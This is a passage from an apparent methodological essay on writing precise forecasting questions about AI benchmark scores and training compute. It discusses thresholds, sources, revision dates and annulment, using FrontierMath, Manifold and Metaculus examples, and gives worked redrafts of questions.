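A question should name the benchmark version, the tasks, the harness and the number of attempts, because changing any of them can move a score across the threshold. Writers can also make the criteria too strict by accident. Manifold's question *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark* required a score on the full benchmark, "not a subset", that Epoch AI had reported or acknowledged. But Epoch leaves its public problems out of its own tests, so a literal reading would exclude Epoch's own scores. A writer can catch such mistakes by checking whether an existing score would meet the criteria.

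Thresholds need to be far enough from the likely scores that chance won't decide the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by solving one more of the 48 problems than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that was not statistically significant. That difference would still have settled a question about which company held the record.

Nobody knows where scores will be in a year, so it is often better to ask for the score itself. A yes-or-no question can also be settled by degrees. With a 90% threshold, the question could resolve to 0 at a score of 88% or less, to 1 at 92% or more, and in proportion between them. A one-point error would then move the outcome by at most 0.25 instead of reversing it, and the Brier score would still reward honest forecasts. Manifold allows such partial resolutions, but Metaculus doesn't for yes-or-no questions.

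Faults in a test may put a threshold near the top of the scale out of reach. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* had 293 forecasters and resolved no. One listed reason to doubt a yes was that the benchmark's error rate was "probably 10%". Epoch later found a much higher rate, so even a perfect mathematician would probably have scored below 85%.

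The rules should also state whether unreleased models count. Including them makes sense for a question about the best AI in existence, but the developer will often be the only source for their scores. If only released models count, the writer still has to decide whether to include those that outsiders test after the deadline. Manifold's 2026 FrontierMath market lets the judge include them if late testing gave them no unfair advantage, such as a harness that didn't exist until 2027.

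### Sources, dates and revisions

If several bodies might publish a score, the question should rank them in order of precedence. In November 2025, the creator of an open Manifold market about the best AI system still hadn't decided whether to use Epoch's score or the highest reported one. On another Manifold market, a trader explained that an earlier version of the market had already paid out based on OpenAI's score of 32% on FrontierMath. He admitted that the payout might have to be reversed if AI Digest, the named source, rejected that score.

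A ranking doesn't help if the sources never publish the figure. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 automatically written questions, the expert annulled three, all because data were unavailable. For two of the three, the permitted sources had never published that kind of data.

Independent results take time, so the question needs a waiting period after it closes. For a question about a maximum over some period, GJ Open uses the latest data available on the closing date, which would miss a model released in December but not independently tested until January. Under ARC Prize's 30-day rule, one month could be too short for a model released at the end of December, so two months seems reasonable.

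Platforms also treat revisions differently. GJ Open normally uses the first figure released and ignores later changes, while Metaculus sometimes changes a resolution that it finds was wrong given the information available at the time. On January 23, 2026, Epoch AI reported problems with two Tier 4 questions that had affected earlier scores, and regraded some models' old answers. Each Tier 4 question is worth about 2 points, so a correction to one could change the outcome of a forecast that had closed on December 31.

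The rules should set a date after which revisions no longer count, and the judge should save a copy of the source on that date because the original figure may not remain available. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions that in 2002 Enron restated its earnings for 1998–2001, and that many databases no longer show the original numbers.

### A worked example

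The question "Will an AI model score at least 90% on benchmark X by 31 December?", where X is an invented test with 500 tasks, is loosely specified, and real questions can be almost as loose. For example, Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* accepts any credible report, including a blog post, and sets no limit on computation.

Here are three ways the year might end:

1. On December 10, a developer releases a model and reports 92%. Nobody else tests it. One judge might accept the score, while another might annul the question because no outsider has confirmed it.
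2. The developer reports 92%, but in January an independent evaluator gets 86%. A judge who acted in December has already resolved the question yes. A judge who waited would probably say no.
3. In November, the benchmark's maintainers correct 40 faulty answers. The best model scored 87% in October and gets 92% on the corrected version in December. Both are scores on "benchmark X".

The following version gives one answer in each case. "Evaluator Y" stands for a named independent organisation.

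For example, a question could ask whether a publicly available AI model will score at least 90% on benchmark X by December 31, 2027. The test is version 2.1 of X, with all its tasks, its standard harness and one attempt per task. If a tester repeats a run with the same settings, the average counts. If it tries several reasoning levels, the highest average counts. A model counts if the public could use or download it by the end of December 31 (UTC), and test results count if they appear by February 29, 2028. Evaluator Y's score for a model decides. If Y has published none, the developer's score decides, provided the developer says it followed the testing rules above. If the maintainers correct or remove faulty tasks without adding new ones, a tester's score on the corrected version replaces its score on version 2.1. Other new versions don't count. The judge saves the relevant pages on February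 29, 2028, and ignores later changes. If no model has a qualifying score of at least 90%, the question resolves no.

In the first case, the question resolves yes if the developer used the standard harness. It resolves no in the second, because Y's 86% takes priority, and yes in the third, because Y's new score replaces the old one.

Rule 3 can still give a wrong answer. Y's lower score might come from a connection fault, as some of Grok 4's failures on FrontierMath did, though two months give Y some time to find it. The rule also excludes developers' scores from their own harnesses. A writer who wants to know what the best AI *system* can do should accept those scores if the developer describes the harness, and use the higher score. The second case would then resolve yes. Either version is defensible, but the question's title has to match the version chosen, because many people will read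 only the title.

Rule 4 is also a choice. For the 2025 FrontierMath market, Eli Lifland told traders on Manifold that the original problems would count even if the benchmark changed, and that he would make a best guess if Epoch couldn't supply a score. His 2026 market accepts an updated version instead. Traders could dispute whether its difficulty is "comparable", but the judge has a way to settle the question. Metaculus may have annulled the Tier 4 part of its benchmark question because FrontierMath was corrected in June 2026. It resolved the other three parts.

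### A compute question

For training compute, a single threshold asks for more precision than outsiders usually have. A redraft of RAND's question about 10²⁷ FLOP could name Epoch as the only estimator, so that a developer's statement no longer takes priority, and use the range around each estimate:

For example, the question could be whether Epoch AI's estimates will show that a model released by December 31, 2027 used more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training. The answer is "yes" if at least one model's entire 90% range is above 10²⁷, and "no" if every model's entire range is below it. The answer is "too close to call" if no model's entire range is above 10²⁷ but at least one range includes it. Epoch's own definition of training compute applies, and models without a numerical estimate don't count. The judge uses Epoch's database as of June 30, 2028, or the last saved copy if Epoch has stopped publishing.

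Epoch's best label allows for an error of a factor of three, so a yes needs an estimate above 3 × 10²⁷. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶, would be too close to call. A developer can still influence the answer by publishing details that let Epoch narrow the range, but can't settle it by choosing which stages to include.

Forecasters can predict the middle outcome and be scored on it. If they give it 70%, a reader learns that outsiders probably won't be able to tell. Someone who mainly wants to know how fast compute is growing could instead ask for Epoch's highest central estimate, on a logarithmic scale.

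### Annulment or a wrong answer

Strict rules exclude more doubtful figures, but they also cause more delays and annulments. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A* argues that annulment (N/A) should be a last resort because it wastes people's research, takes back profits from traders who had already sold, and makes people less willing to work carefully on the next question.

Wrong resolutions damage the scores more than annulments do, though. In the earlier Brier-score example, the better-informed forecaster won by 0.15 when the question resolved correctly and lost by 0.45 when it didn't, so one wrong resolution cancels the gain from three right ones. An annulled question leaves the forecasters' scores unchanged. If loose rules settle 100 such questions with 10 errors, the better-informed forecaster finishes ahead by 90 × 0.15 − 10 × 0.45 = 9.0 points. Strict rules that cut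 the errors to two would produce a larger lead as long as they annulled fewer than 32 of the 100 questions.

That calculation assumes annulments are equally likely whatever the true answer is. Often they aren't. Suppose a question is annulled unless an independent evaluator tests the model in time, and evaluators get to 90% of the models that truly pass but only 60% of those that don't, because they test the most impressive models first. If the chance of a true pass is 30%, the chance of a yes among the questions that survive is:

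0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

A reader who took this as the chance that the model can pass would overestimate that chance by 9 points. The Manifold essay warns of a deliberate version, in which a market's creator bets on yes and then, once the answer is clearly no, argues that the question was ambiguous. The essay accepts annulment if the rules state the condition for it in advance and that condition doesn't favour one side.

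The redraft for benchmark X avoids annulment by using the developer's score if the preferred score is unavailable, and resolving to "no" if neither is available. This biases the question toward "no", because a capable model that nobody tests under the right conditions counts as a failure. Metaculus tolerates some imbalance of this kind if the question has a clear way to resolve to either "yes" or "no".

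Detailed rules also take time to write and apply. Bosse and colleagues found that careful manual resolution took 13 minutes on average, just within Metaculus' usual limit, and as long as 55. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* includes the objection that many people would not bother to write questions if they had to be as precise as those on Metaculus.

Question writers can also leave some details to be decided later. *Systematizing epistemics* contrasts this approach, in which they state principles and a procedure, with writing the details in advance. Manifold's 2026 FrontierMath rules do some of both. They exclude particular methods, but also let Lifland adjust or disqualify a score if training on the test problems substantially raised it, without specifying how he should calculate the adjustment. For its most important questions, Metaculus appoints a "Resolution Council"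 of one or more people to make the decision. This works best when forecasters know and trust the judge. It is less suitable for a market with a lot of money at stake, where every use of discretion will anger someone.

### Asking what a developer will announce

Sometimes the announcement itself is what matters, as when a company decides whether its model has reached a dangerous level on the company's own scale. FutureSearch's example is whether Anthropic will make a "formal public ASL-4-equivalent determination", where ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's safety levels. An investor might also want to know what score a company will advertise, even if no one can reproduce it.

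The question should use "report" or "announce" in its title and state that other sources don't count. It should also ask for something definite. Metaculus advises against questions that depend on someone using particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vague language, but it makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms. So "Will OpenAI report at least 90% on X?" is a better question than "Will OpenAI admit that its model is dangerous?"

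If readers also care about the model's ability, and an independent evaluator is likely to test it, the writer should ask a second question about the evaluator's score. Both questions need to cover the same model, benchmark version and threshold. Suppose forecasters give a 55% chance that the developer will report a score of at least 90%, and a 35% chance that Evaluator Y will. Those forecasts imply at least a 20% chance that the developer will report such a score and Y won't.

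A Metaculus conditional pair can make this more precise. One half would ask whether Y will report at least 90% if the developer does, and Metaculus annuls that half if the developer doesn't. If Y never reports a pass without the developer also reporting one, the forecasts above imply an answer of 35/55, or 64%. A reader who sees the developer report a pass on launch day should therefore be 64% confident that an independent test will confirm it.

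Forecasters could also predict the gap, in points, between a developer's score and an outsider's. Past examples range from about 1 point on GPQA Diamond to 8 for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified. But a developer that expects outsiders to get a much lower score has a reason not to publish its own. The measured gaps could therefore be smaller than they would be if every developer published, so it is worth asking separately whether the developer will publish a score.
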